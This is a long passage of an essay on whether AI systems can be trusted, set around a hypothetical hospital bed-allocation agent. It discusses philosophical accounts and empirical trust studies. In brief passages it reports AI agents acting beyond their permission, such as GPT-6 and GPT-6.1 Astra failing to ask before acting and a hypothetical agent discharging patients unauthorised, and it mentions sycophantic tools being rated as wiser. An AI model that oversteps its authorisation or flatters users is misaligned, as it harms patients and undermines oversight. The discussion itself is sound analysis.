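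Ryan's argument covers only narrow AI (systems designed for specific tasks), and he set general AI aside as speculative. Agents built on language models now write software, search for information and hold conversations, so they don't fit neatly into his narrow category. His reasons would still apply to them if they feel nothing and can't be held responsible for what they do.

Ryan's claim about responsibility is weaker than it looks. A hospital may call a junior doctor trustworthy and still have to answer for her mistakes. Andreas Matthias had argued that it is unfair to blame the makers of a machine that learns, because nobody has enough control over what it does. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a carmaker to disclaim responsibility for a crash just because the car made its own decisions. But if a company stays responsible however independently its product acts, it also stays responsible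 when people call the product trustworthy. At most, people might forget whom to hold responsible because they call the product trustworthy.

### What the European guidelines ask for

Ryan criticised the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission had set up. Ryan reports that the group accepted that people don't usually call machines trustworthy but wanted to apply the term to AI anyway. The group meant the term to cover the technology, the people and organisations behind it, and the wider system in which they use it.

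Some of the group's members disliked the idea of trustworthy AI. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) quotes one of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who called it "conceptual nonsense".

The guidelines rest on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people should be able to find out how a system works and, as far as possible, why it decided as it did. From these, the group derived seven requirements:

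- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental wellbeing
- accountability

This differs greatly from a demand for reliability. Dr Lind's agent might choose correctly on 999 nights out of 1,000 and still fail the first requirement, because nobody can oversee its choice before it takes effect. It might also fail the fourth if the hospital couldn't explain to the man's family why he stayed on the ward.

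Ryan makes the guidelines sound stranger than they are. He quotes the group's call for trustworthiness from "all actors and processes" in the system's surroundings, and correctly adds in brackets that this includes the technology itself. But much of what the group asks for is work that only people can do, such as overseeing the system, looking after its data and answering for its results. Ryan wants companies to do these things too, and he quotes the guidelines with approval on accountability. So he and the group mostly agree about who should do what, but disagree about whether software can be trustworthy.

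Zanotti and colleagues defend the word as useful because they think it reminds people that good performance isn't enough. Programs that detect skin cancer, for example, have matched or outperformed doctors in tests, but some do much worse on dark skin, which an overall accuracy figure can hide.

Ryan could reply that unequal accuracy is still a fact about reliability, which the hospital can find by measuring each group separately. That seems right, but the reply doesn't work for requirements such as oversight or accountability, because no error rate, however detailed, shows whether someone will answer for the errors.

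Zanotti and colleagues conclude that trust in people and trust in AI are two notions with a common core. Both start from reliability but also require something ethical, and both give a vulnerable person a guarantee that doesn't come from evidence about performance. If you ask a colleague to hold an old ladder while you climb it, their moral obligation not to let you fall on purpose gives you some assurance. They think the values and ethical limits built into an AI system can play a similar part.

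This answers the charge of nonsense, because a word can have a second, related meaning. The comparison with Jessie is less convincing. Jessie's obligation helps you because Jessie understands it and can act on it. A limit built into software helps you only if it works, which is a matter of performance, or if someone has committed to making sure it works, in which case the guarantee comes from that person.

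### Trust that asks nothing of the trustee

Nguyen describes a kind of trust that people can have in almost anything. To trust something in this sense is to have an unquestioning attitude towards it, which is a general disposition to rely on it without wondering whether it will work. The disposition comes in degrees and can survive an occasional doubt. For example, you trust firm ground when you walk across it thinking about something else. If you cross a muddy field full of gopher holes, you still rely on the ground, but you don't trust it, so you test it before each step.

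Nguyen thinks ordinary speech supports his view. A guide to trail running tells runners not to trust wooden stiles, meaning that they should slow down and test them, not that they should avoid them. People who have lived through earthquakes write that they no longer trust the ground. He argues that objects can betray us, much as our memory or shaking hands can. When we stop questioning a thing, we make it part of how we act, and its failure shocks us.

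Nguyen argues against the view that trust in an artefact is really trust in its designers. His example is a climber deciding whether to use an old rope, who needs to know what has happened to that particular rope and can't learn this from the manufacturer's good intentions. He adds that the people who build machine-learning systems often can't explain how those systems work.

His account describes Dr Lind's two hours in theatre well. She has to put the beds out of her mind, and the agent needs neither a motive nor a commitment for her to do so. But for the same reason, she can't use the account to decide whether she should. People can have an unquestioning attitude towards a rotten floor as easily as towards a sound one. This attitude also differs from the one that leads to complaints. If the floor gives way, you may be about as shocked whoever owns the building, but you have a grievance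 only if someone ought to have repaired it. Nguyen offers the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside those directed at people, and he isn't trying to show that objects deserve moral criticism. Ryan could accept that this form exists and still deny that AI can properly be trusted in the ways people are.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh also thinks that people can trust robots. He argues that we usually find ourselves trusting because of relations we are already in, and he rejects the view that separate individuals assess one another and then decide whether to trust. He thinks robots can become part of these relations. A robot may also appear to us as a kind of other person. According to Ryan, Coeckelbergh thinks that this can support "virtual trust" or "quasi trust" even if the robot fails the usual criteria. Ryan calls such trust misplaced.

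Coeckelbergh is probably right about how most staff come to trust the agent. A nurse who joins the ward in its third year finds everyone already relying on it and never decides whether to trust it. But her trust is only as well founded as her colleagues', and they may have stopped questioning the agent after one good winter. On this account, the agent needs a place in the life of the ward or a convincing appearance to be trusted, and it could have either while making bad decisions.

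### Whether people need to be able to distrust software

Viehoff suggests asking which concept of trust it would be best for us to have. He finds that a narrow concept, which applies only to agents, and a broad one, which also covers ropes and software, would each serve us well if everyone used the same one and knew what it meant. We could use the narrow concept to distinguish relying on a person's goodwill from relying on his habits, and the broad one to distinguish using a tool cautiously from depending on it unquestioningly. Neither concept is good for drawing the other's distinction. For example, if trust is an unquestioning attitude, Kant's neighbours trusted him as soon as they stopped checking whether he was on time, even if they were relying only on his habits.

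In practice people don't all use one concept of trust. Ryan worries that someone may call an AI system trustworthy because it works well, and then half assume that it also cares about her or can take the blame. Viehoff describes this as a gap between the concept people think they are using and the one they actually use. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, her children's school might define a parent as a biological mother or father, but in practice treat whoever looks after the child as the parent.

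Ryan would close the gap by stopping people from using the word "trust" for machines. Viehoff points out that we could instead teach people that the word implies less when they use it for machines. He also cites experimental work in which people who were willing to assess AI in terms of trust were no more likely to hold it fully responsible.

Viehoff's main argument for the broader concept is about distrust. If software is not the kind of thing anyone can trust, nobody can distrust it either, and a critic can only say she has decided not to rely on it. If Dr Lind tells the hospital's managers that she distrusts the agent, managers who accept Ryan's view can answer that she has made a category mistake. Viehoff thinks that people who have little choice about the technology they use need a stronger way to object. He adds that open distrust may push designers to meet a higher standard, because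 they learn from it that people expect more than a working product.

The point about protest is good, but Dr Lind could protest without the broader concept. She could say that the agent has overstepped its limits on four nights and that she distrusts the firm's assurances about it. Unlike "I distrust the agent", this would tell the managers what is wrong and who should fix it. Viehoff's case is stronger when nobody has been dishonest. OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably ask for permission, and dropped the release. We could naturally say that the company distrusted its model without supposing that it distrusted itself. Ryan could still translate this into a claim that the model didn't reliably stay within its limits.

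### Whether an agent can make a promise

Hawley's account seems the most promising for machines because it doesn't require any particular motive. But it does require a commitment, which is more than a prediction. A forecaster who says that it will stay dry is mistaken if it rains, but a colleague who tells Dr Lind that he will cover her shift and then stays at home has acted wrongly and owes her an explanation.

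An agent built on a language model can easily produce the words of a promise. Suppose the bed agent writes, "I will not discharge any patient without a doctor's approval," and an hour later discharges one without approval. To decide whether it has broken a commitment or wrongly predicted its own behavior, we can compare it with the colleague.

Only Dr Lind can release her colleague from his promise, but the supplier's engineers can change the agent's instructions at noon without asking her, so that it discharges patients freely that night. The colleague also knows what he has promised. If the hospital runs six copies of the agent and one of them writes the sentence, the other five may have no record of it, and neither will the first if it restarts at midnight. If the colleague lets her down, he can make amends by working one of her night shifts, which is a sacrifice for him. The agent can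 work a hundred night shifts without giving anything up, as far as we know.

The hospital could remove some of these differences. It could keep a permanent record of what the agent tells staff, make every copy of the agent follow it and forbid any change without Dr Lind's consent. She could then rely on the agent's word much more. But the people who maintained the record and refused changes, rather than the agent, would be keeping the promise in force.

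She can also treat the agent's statements as evidence without deciding whether they are promises. If it has written 200 times that it would ask before acting, and did ask on 195 of those occasions, she can expect it to do as it says about 97.5% of the time. She shouldn't assume such a figure before it has been measured, because an agent that can state a limit won't necessarily keep to it, as GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in the AI Security Institute's tests showed.

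Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish documents that set out how they want their models to behave. If a published rule forbids unauthorised discharges, Dr Lind can call one a breach of the rule and not just a surprise. Whether the developer has also broken a commitment to her depends on what it promised. Suppose the agent makes two such discharges in 1,000 nights. If the developer guaranteed that there would be none, it has broken its word. If it only undertook to train the model towards the rule and to report failures, it may have done everything it promised.

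Someone might reply that training makes the rules the agent's own, since doctors also learn their professional code from other people and we still regard the commitment as theirs. The comparison is partly fair, because an agent might understand the rules and apply them sensibly to cases that nobody foresaw, as a good doctor does. But a doctor who breaks her code has to answer for it, and she can lose her licence and her living. If a hospital withdraws an agent, the hospital's patients and the agent's supplier bear the consequences. While that is so, it seems better to say that the agent follows the rules, more or less reliably, and that the people who deploy it have the commitment.

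### Obligations that come from a function

One way to resist this conclusion is to look for obligations that don't require anyone to be answerable for them. We say that a heart ought to pump blood without thinking that a failing heart has done wrong. Donati describes an account by Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp in which an AI system's function gives it obligations, and the system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to fulfil them. The function may come from the designer's intentions or from the useful performance that keeps the system in use.

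This account explains why different systems need different qualities. A credit-scoring program may have to explain its results so that people can see why it turned them down for a mortgage, while a diagnostic program may not need to if patients wouldn't understand its explanations.

But suppose the designers built the bed agent to raise survival, while the hospital keeps renewing the contract because the agent shortens stays by favouring patients who recover quickly. If an agent's function is whatever keeps it in use, the bed agent is trustworthy when it shortens stays, even if more patients die. Donati objects that accounts like this neglect the moral side of our dealings with machines. She places artificial agents between people and objects because a driverless car, unlike a bookshelf, may have to decide whom to hit. This difference explains why people might want to trust the car, but it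 doesn't show that the car can owe them anything.

On Philip Nickel's account, as Viehoff describes it, to trust a diagnostic system is to give it discretion over something you value and to expect that it will, and ought to, serve its purpose. If it fails, you blame the designer. Viehoff objects that if you feel betrayed by the engineer, you were trusting the engineer all along. But I may expect one thing of the system and another of the person behind it. A blind man expects his guide dog to stop at the kerb. If it walks into the road, he may blame the trainer, but it would be odd to insist that he had been trusting only the trainer. Nickel's account seems to describe what many people mean when they say they trust a machine, though it still leaves the commitments with people.

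### What "trusting the system" means

Dr Lind might say she trusts the system and mean the whole arrangement of software, staff and rules. Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani defend this kind of trust in networks that include people and artificial agents. They build on the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker's idea that we trust whole settings by default, without picking out anyone in them. If you get poor service on a flight, for instance, you may resent the airline without resenting any particular employee.

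Ryan replies that the example works against them. If we trust the airline and not its individual staff, then we should trust the company that uses an AI system and not the system. People disagree about whether an organisation can have commitments beyond those of its members, but it is much easier to see how a hospital could have them than how its software could. A hospital can sign a contract, honour it after the original managers have left and pay compensation when it fails.

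On Hawley's account, Dr Lind would trust the supplier and the hospital to meet their commitments about the agent, but would only rely on the agent itself. She needs different evidence for each, because an honest supplier may still sell an agent that is bad at comparing head injuries with pneumonia. An agent that is excellent now may also come from a dishonest supplier and get worse with the next update. It can also help to identify exactly which commitments each party has made.

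| What could go wrong | Who could commit to preventing it | What they would undertake |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has never faced patients like tonight's | The supplier | To disclose which patients it tested the agent on, and the results for each group |
| An update changes how the agent chooses | The supplier | To warn the hospital and let it test the new version first |
| The agent discharges someone without permission | The hospital | To block discharges that no doctor has approved |
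| Casualties arrive from a train crash | The hospital | To have a nurse call Dr Lind out of theatre |
| Someone uses the agent for decisions it was not meant to make | Dr Lind | To switch it on only for the beds |

Even if everyone kept these commitments, the agent could still give the bed to the wrong patient, as it does on three nights in a hundred. Nobody would have betrayed the patient, just as a surgeon who operates well doesn't betray a patient who dies. But the family could fairly ask why the hospital accepted that error rate, and the managers who accepted it would owe them an answer.

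The case would be different if an overnight update made the agent choose wrongly and the supplier had never undertaken to give any warning. Dr Lind may have assumed that it would, but on Hawley's account her trust was a mistake, because the supplier had no commitment to meet. She should find out whether there is a commitment before she goes into theatre, and if nobody will take it on, she has a reason to hold the bed until five.

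## What makes people trust artificial agents: the experiments

Most nurses who work with the bed agent will come to trust or distrust it, though few will ever read the supplier's contract or the panel's audits. Psychologists study what causes these attitudes. On one common view, people's trust in a machine depends on how they feel about it and how well they expect it to perform. This is a claim about what causes trust, so it could be true even if the feelings were misplaced and the expectations wrong.

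### Cognitive and affective trust

The view comes from research on trust between people. In *Trust as a Social Reality* (1985), the sociologists J. David Lewis and Andrew Weigert argued that everyday trust mixes reasons with feeling. They thought that trust would only be prediction without the feeling, and only faith without the reasons. In 1995, the management scholar Daniel McAllister applied the distinction to cooperation at work. Cognitive trust is based on evidence of what someone can do, while affective trust is based on an emotional response to them. You can have one without much of the other, such as when you trust the competence of an accountant you dislike.

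This research treats feeling as one of two bases of trust, though some philosophers hold that trust is itself an emotion. Everett and colleagues describe affective trust as the less rational kind. That seems fair for a feeling that comes from a pleasant voice, but less so for one that comes from a year of watching someone work.

John Lee and Katrina See brought these ideas to machines in *Trust in Automation* (2004). They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, people base this attitude on three kinds of information:

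- Performance is what the system does, such as how often the bed agent chooses correctly.
- Process is how it works, for instance whether it compares survival estimates or just takes the first record it opens.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, which might be to save lives or to shorten stays.

A nurse may have information about only one of these. If she knows that the hospital bought the agent to save lives, she knows its purpose, but she can't infer its error rate from that.

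In a comment piece for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, Ella Glikson argues that the harder it is to judge a system's performance, the more people's trust depends on emotion. People like a machine more when it has human-like features, and they then assume that it is also good at its job. For example, giving an automated car a human name can lead people to expect it to drive reliably.

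If she is right, feelings should matter more for the agent that assigns intensive care beds than for one that schedules scans, because its mistakes are harder to detect. A clerk can spot a double-booked scan the next morning, but nobody can observe how a patient who stayed on the ward would have done in intensive care.

Glikson's own evidence suggests that this is only part of the explanation. She cites several laboratory studies in which people trusted human-like robots even when the robots were clearly performing badly, so feeling outweighed performance that people were able to judge. To test her claim, researchers could give some people a warm version of an agent and others a plain one, and show its error rate to half of each group. If she is right, warmth should raise trust most among those who haven't seen the error rate.

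### Trust which system, to do what?

People's reasons for trusting a system also depend on the kind of system. Everett and colleagues describe a 2023 meta-analysis by Kaplan and three co-authors, which pooled the results of earlier studies. Performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI it compared, but it was a better predictor for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for chatbots and social robots. People also trusted systems more if they saw them as benevolent and as following rules.

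Researchers now often separate performance trust, which is confidence that a system is capable and reliable, from moral trust, which is confidence that it is ethical and sincere. People can place moral trust in a system that has no morals if they judge it as if it did. In a 2026 preprint, Claessens and Everett compared 20 AI systems and found that both kinds of trust were associated with higher overall trust. Performance was the stronger indicator for some systems, such as the AI in Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones.

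This makes sense, because people who use a map mostly want to arrive, and hardly any of them worry about its intentions. The bed agent is probably somewhere in between. A nurse might think it predicts survival very well and still not trust it, because she suspects it favours patients who will leave sooner. A better accuracy figure from the hospital wouldn't address that suspicion.

A single figure for "trust in AI" doesn't show how trust varies with what the AI is used for. In a 2025 survey of 48,340 people by Gillespie and colleagues, almost half said they were willing to trust AI. Respondents were more willing to trust AI in healthcare than generative AI or AI for managing staff. Another survey, of 10,000 people in 20 countries, found that people feared AI more in occupations where the abilities they expected it to have were a poor match for those they thought the job needed.

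Average trust also differs greatly between countries. Everett and colleagues cite a review of more than 500 studies in which it ranged from 47.39 in Spain to 79.80 in Malaysia, on a scale from 0 to 100. They warn that some of this variation may reflect how people answer questionnaires. If Malaysians tend to give high scores to everything, the 32-point gap overstates the difference in trust. But this habit can't explain all of the variation, because it would raise the scores of all systems together, and Gillespie's survey found that cultures also differ in which systems they trust most.

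People who readily trust other people also tend to trust automation. In an English sample, the correlation between the two tendencies was about 0.45, so each accounted for only about 20% of the variation in the other (0.45² ≈ 0.20). The hospital therefore couldn't reliably predict which nurses would trust the agent by asking them whether they trust their neighbours.

Experiments can show how performance trust and moral trust respond to the same event. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants rated a human or a robot that had recommended either action or inaction. On a scale from 0 to 7, advisers who recommended action averaged 4.4 for moral trust, and those who recommended inaction averaged 3.8. The recommendation also affected how capable the advisers seemed, especially the robot. It scored 5.2 for capacity when it recommended action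 and 3.9 when it recommended inaction, while the human scored 4.7 and 4.2. The robot's scores differed by 1.3 points even though one recommendation is very weak evidence of how capable an adviser is.

### Advice that people distrust and follow

In studies of moral advice, people say they distrust AI but are still influenced by it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian, meaning it recommended whatever would do the most good overall. They still moved their own judgements towards the AI's advice, and moved them further when the advice was deontological, meaning it followed a rule against certain acts even when breaking the rule would do more good. Everett and colleagues report that AI and human advisers changed people's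 judgements by similar amounts.

Wolff found much the same in a dissertation on nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save others. Deontological advice led more people to make deontological choices, while utilitarian advice had little effect. It hardly mattered whether the advice came from a human or an AI. In a second study with twenty everyday dilemmas, both selfish and altruistic advice changed people's decisions, and the AI was again as persuasive as the human.

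This may be less of a contradiction than it seems. If someone you distrust points out that you have forgotten a patient's allergy, you can check the chart and change your mind without trusting them any more than before. But people don't always need a reason they can check. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) makes this point in its title, and Everett and colleagues suggest that people may find the advice good enough on its own.

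It is also doubtful that changing your mind about an imaginary dilemma counts as trust. The participants kept the final say and had nothing at stake, while Dr Lind gives up the decision and may lose a patient. Everett and colleagues note that many researchers would call the participants' change of mind persuasion. Part of the gap between trust and behaviour may therefore come from using "trust" to mean both being persuaded and handing over a decision.

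People's stated preferences may depend as much on who gives the advice as on the advice itself. ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026) describes Wharton School research in which participants said they preferred ethical advice from a human, but struggled to tell human advice from AI advice. They also became less averse to AI as they saw more of its advice. Preferring a human could still be reasonable, because a human can be held responsible for bad advice. If that is the reason for the preference, familiarity with the AI's advice would be no reason to give it up.

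A comparison of participants in India and in OECD countries, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also found that people's choices did not match their stated trust. Indian participants had more trust in the capacities of human experts, while OECD participants had more trust in those of AI. Yet whether advice came from a human or an AI made little difference to either group's preference for it.

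*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. If Dr Lind reviews the agent's choices in the morning, she will probably read its reasons most carefully when she disagrees with the choice. If the agent reached the right answer because of which scanner the nurses had used, she would not notice until the same reasoning produced a wrong answer.

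### Explanations or results

Many engineers hope that people will trust a system more if they can see how it works. Kartik Hosanagar and three colleagues compared the effect on trust of seeing how a system works with that of learning whether its earlier predictions came true. Knowledge at Wharton describes their two online experiments, with 800 and 711 participants. Participants predicted whether couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date, first on their own and then after seeing an AI's prediction. They earned more money for better predictions.

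The researchers measured trust by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from her first estimate towards the AI's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

Someone who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and settles on 60% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it. It can exceed 1, as in one example of overtrust where a user starts at 25%, sees the AI's estimate of 50% and moves to 75%, a weight of 2.

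Feedback on outcomes affected trust more than interpretability, which had no significant effect. Participants' trust in the AI rose or fell depending on whether following it had recently helped them, and some stopped trusting it after a single failure. Neither feedback nor interpretability improved their predictions by much, so an increase in trust did not bring an equally large improvement in performance.

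People who respond to results are at least responding to evidence, but they may read too much into it. If the AI is perfectly calibrated, three in ten couples to whom it gives a 70% chance of a second date will not want one. Results could mislead staff who use the bed agent even more, since both patients sometimes die after a correct choice. Over 30 nights like the first one, the chance of this happening at least once is 96%.

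A scenario study seems to contradict the finding about interpretability. In *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) asked 320 people recruited online to read and rate two descriptions each of a decision made with AI, which gave 640 ratings. One description was about planning meals for a customer, and the other was about setting a prison sentence. Six other details varied at random, which gave 128 different descriptions. The table shows the average ratings of trustworthiness, on a scale from 1 to 4, and, in the last column, the share of the variation that each detail explained after allowing for the others.

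| What varied | Average rating | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | 2.4 for meals, 2.0 for prison | 8% |
| Who decides | 2.3 for a human with AI, 2.2 for AI alone | Under 1% |
| Who trained the model | 2.3 for data scientists, 2.1 for automated training | 2% |
| Whether people can see why it decided | 2.4 if so, 2.1 if not | 7% |
| Information on training and testing | 2.4 with, 2.0 without | 10% |
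| Information on decisions about other people | 2.3 with, 2.2 without | 1% |
| Information on the model's confidence | 2.3 with, 2.2 without | Under 1% |

Overall, the differences in ratings based on who decides and on information about confidence could be due to chance. But information about confidence raised ratings by 0.2 to 0.3 points when the AI decided alone, and made almost no difference when a human made the final decision. This makes sense, since a warning from the agent matters most when nobody else is checking.

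However, the participants never saw any confidence levels. They were responding favourably to a promise of openness, since they read only that information about the model's confidence would be available. That description would have fitted an agent that admitted to guessing every time as well as one that was nearly always sure.

The result for interpretability has the same limitation, which may explain why it conflicts with Hosanagar's experiments. People who read about a prison sentence say they want to be able to see the reasons for it, while people who can win money by using an AI's prediction well seem to care more about whether it works. The same person could respond in both ways. Everett and colleagues describe the wider evidence on interpretability and trust as mixed.

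The largest effect in the table partly reflects how Ashoori and Weisz measured trustworthiness. One of the four statements on their scale was that the decision maker needs more information about how the model was trained and tested, and agreeing with it lowered the score. Participants who had just read that no such information existed could hardly disagree. The effect is probably still real, because people also liked the process more when they were given this information, and the questions about liking didn't mention it.

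The comparison of stakes is less clear because a prison sentence differs from a meal plan in many ways besides its seriousness. Participants worried that an AI judge would repeat the biases of past courts. They also worried that it would lack empathy, a concern nobody raised about meals. A better test would keep the subject the same, for example by comparing a meal plan for a healthy customer with one for a customer who has a dangerous allergy.

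Explanations can also be valuable without increasing trust. If an explanation showed Dr Lind that the agent was relying on the portable scanner, she ought to trust it less. A study that counted only increases in trust would record that explanation as a failure.

### Warmth and confident wording

Researchers have also varied how machines speak. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, reports an experiment on whether people prefer a friendly adviser or a logical one. According to PsyPost, participants chatted for about six minutes with a chatbot that was either warm, expressing care and using emojis, or formal and efficient. They then read a moral dilemma that involved either life and death or harm with no risk of death. The chatbot gave a prewritten answer that either accepted a trade-off or refused to cause harm.

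People's trust depended on how well the chatbot's style suited the severity of the dilemma, and neither style won their trust in general. A developer therefore can't rely on emojis to raise trust in every situation, but could learn which style suits which situation. Matching the two would be a more effective way to win undeserved trust, since the chatbot's answers came from a script.

Flattery may have a broader effect on how people judge AI tools. Everett and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint in which people rated sycophantic tools, which tell users what they want to hear, as more intelligent and more moral. If a tool agreed with Dr Lind's first impression of every patient, she might therefore think it wise even though it no longer gave her an independent second opinion.

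Other cues affect how much trust people report more than how they act. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) describes an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which participants took advice from agents of different appearance. Participants tended to report more trust in agents that looked more human, but whether they followed the advice depended mainly on its quality. This is the reverse of the studies of moral advice, where people reported less trust in AI but followed its advice about as much.

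The same review covers 53 studies of the uncanny valley, the idea that machines become unsettling when they look almost but not quite human. Many found that eeriness lowers trust, while others found no effect. Most of the 53 studies used still pictures or imaginary situations and asked people how much they trusted the agent. People who find a face creepy in a photograph might stop noticing the creepiness after a week of useful advice, and a study of photographs would miss this.

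The effect of confident wording is less settled. In *Believing the Machine*, Shipton, Hartley and colleagues (2026) propose three experiments with answers in the style of ChatGPT. The first would vary how confident an answer sounds, the second how much detail it gives, and the third both its confidence and its accuracy. The third would be the most informative. If people trusted a confident wrong answer as much as a confident right one, their trust would be coming from the wording rather than the accuracy.

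Language models tend to be most overconfident on hard questions. If confident wording also makes people trust an agent more, people making critical decisions will tend to trust it too much on the questions it most often gets wrong.

### What the questionnaires measure

Most of these findings depend on questionnaires, which don't all measure the same thing. Everett and colleagues point out that the widely used trust in automation scale combines statements about performance, such as "The system is reliable", with statements about morality, such as "The system has integrity". Suppose nurses give one agent 6 out of 7 for reliability and 2 for integrity, and another agent 2 for reliability and 6 for integrity. If the scale weighted the two equally, both agents would score 4, even though the first seems competent but dishonest and the second seems honest but incompetent.

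Newer scales measure trust in an agent's competence separately from trust in its motives. Malle and Ullman's Multidimensional Measure of Trust has 16 items and gives separate scores for reliability, capability, sincerity and ethicality. A hospital could use these scores to see whether it needed to improve the agent's estimates or convince staff that the agent wasn't designed to save money.

Another difficulty is that many scales mix questions about trust with questions about its supposed causes. One three-item scale includes both "I am confident in the AI assistant" and "The AI assistant is reliable". If researchers used it to test whether people trust systems they consider reliable, the answer would be yes almost by definition. The ratings of dependability in the milk-plant experiments had a similar problem.

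Statistical checks on a scale don't remove this problem. Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people answer all the items in a similar way. The three-item scale has an alpha of 0.97, but alpha would also be high if the items all measured a general liking for new technology. A low alpha can be more informative. Ashoori and Weisz dropped a scale that asked people whether they could easily understand what a process does and whether they understood how it works. Its alpha was only 0.11, apparently because these are quite different kinds of understanding.

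Everett and colleagues doubt that researchers can or should fully separate trust from judgements of what a system can do. They may be right about how people think, but anyone who claims that perceived reliability causes trust needs to measure the two separately, for example by asking people how reliable they think a system is and then observing whether they let it make a decision.

Measures of behaviour can mislead too. In the trust game, which comes from economics, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. Some researchers have had an AI play the second role. A participant who sends an AI all her money may consider it honest, or she may just think it has no use for money and so no reason to keep any.

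### When trust falls and use does not

People's stated trust in an AI can fall more than their reliance on it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of people using AI in risky or uncertain situations. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately introduced errors by the AI. After the errors, participants' trust ratings fell modestly, and their reliance on the AI fell even less. In another study, higher risk lowered people's stated trust in AI compared with human advice, but had less effect on what they did.

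Other studies have found that people react to failures faster. Some participants in Hosanagar's experiments gave up on the AI after one failure. Everett and colleagues report that trust falls quickly when algorithms make mistakes, especially on tasks that people consider easy. The bed agent might therefore lose more trust by misreading a date of birth than by misjudging a difficult head injury, even if the first mistake did no harm and the second killed a patient.

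Nobody has yet shown when people overreact to an agent's mistake and when they hardly react. One possible factor is whether they have an alternative to relying on the agent. A participant who distrusts an AI's view of a speed date can go back to her own guess and lose nothing, while a nurse who distrusts the bed agent at night may have nobody else to ask.

Some people also say that they trust a system but don't use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the risk seems too high. The model by Mayer and colleagues allows for this, because in it people weigh their trust against the risk before they act.

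People may also use a system for reasons that have little to do with trust. Everett and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which participants reported the results of dice rolls and were more likely to behave dishonestly if they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. They may have valued the algorithm because it spared them from telling the lie themselves. Similarly, a hospital manager could welcome the bed agent because it lets him say that the computer refused the patient, and he would then have a motive not to ask how it works. Researchers who measured trust by how often the hospital used the agent would mistake his enthusiasm for trust.

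Most participants in these studies also had very little at stake. Ashoori and Weisz paid theirs $1.25 each, and the answers didn't affect whether anyone went to prison. Fike and colleagues note that in several of the studies they reviewed, the risk was part of a story and couldn't affect the participants. It is hard to know whether people would behave the same way if a mistake could kill someone, and researchers can't ethically test this.

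Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, interviewed seven people who develop or deploy AI systems and seven people affected by decisions made with them. The interviewees said their trust depended more on the other people involved than on features of the system. The sample was small, and the researchers found some of it through friends and colleagues, but the finding is plausible for a hospital. The injured man's brother will never use the agent, so his trust in it will depend largely on whether he trusts Dr Lind. Most experiments leave this influence out, and those that put one person in front of one screen can't detect it.

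### Causes of trust and reasons for it

Researchers can randomly assign participants to either a warm agent or a cold one that is equally accurate. If people trust the warm agent more, warmth rather than accuracy caused the difference. The experiment can't show which group's trust is closer to what the agent deserves. If the agent is excellent, its warmth may have brought people nearer to the right level of trust, though for a poor reason.

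Researchers can't tell whether people trust an agent appropriately unless they also know when the agent is right. Suppose the hospital first tries the bed agent by day as an adviser to two groups of doctors, who can accept or reject its choices. Both groups see the same 1,000 cases, and the agent is right in 900 of them.

| | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted | All choices accepted |
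|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 810 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 890 |
| Second group | 855 of 900 | 35 of 100 | 890 |

Both groups accept 89% of the agent's choices, so a measure of use would show no difference between them. They might also report the same level of trust. But the first group accepts more than twice as many of the agent's mistakes and rejects twice as many of its correct choices.

Few studies compare people's trust with the system's actual performance. None of the six that Fike and colleagues reviewed used a formal measure of this match, known as calibration. On some questionnaires, overtrust even counts as a higher degree of trust. On one that Everett and colleagues list, people score higher if they say they side with the AI over their own judgement when they doubt its result, whether or not the system deserves that confidence.

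Surveys are even less useful for answering the question. If all 48,340 people in Gillespie's survey had said they would trust the bed agent, its error rate would be the same. The hospital could learn from their answers how patients were likely to react to the agent, and perhaps what they would want to know about it.

A hospital that treated trust as the goal could easily make its decisions worse. If it gave the second group of doctors a course that persuaded them to accept everything the agent recommended, their acceptance rate would rise from 89% to 100%. They would accept 45 more correct choices, but also 65 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong choice does 20 times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, as in Dr Lind's calculation, the harm from the course would far outweigh the benefit.

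## Critical decisions in medicine and in war

The woman with pneumonia and the man with the head injury bear the consequences of Dr Lind's decision to rely on the agent, but nobody has asked them whether they trust it. Philosophers disagree about what patients lose when doctors hand such judgements to an agent. A similar dispute concerns weapons that select their own targets, where the people at risk include civilians who have never heard of the weapon.

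### What patients could lose

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, argues that people can rely on medical AI but can't trust it, and that relying on it could weaken trust between patients and doctors. He thinks this trust matters in itself, because a sick person has to put herself in someone else's power and the doctor owes her care in return. It also has practical benefits, since patients who trust their doctors are more likely to seek treatment, keep to it and reveal sensitive facts. His argument runs roughly as follows:

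1. AI systems may come to outperform doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments.
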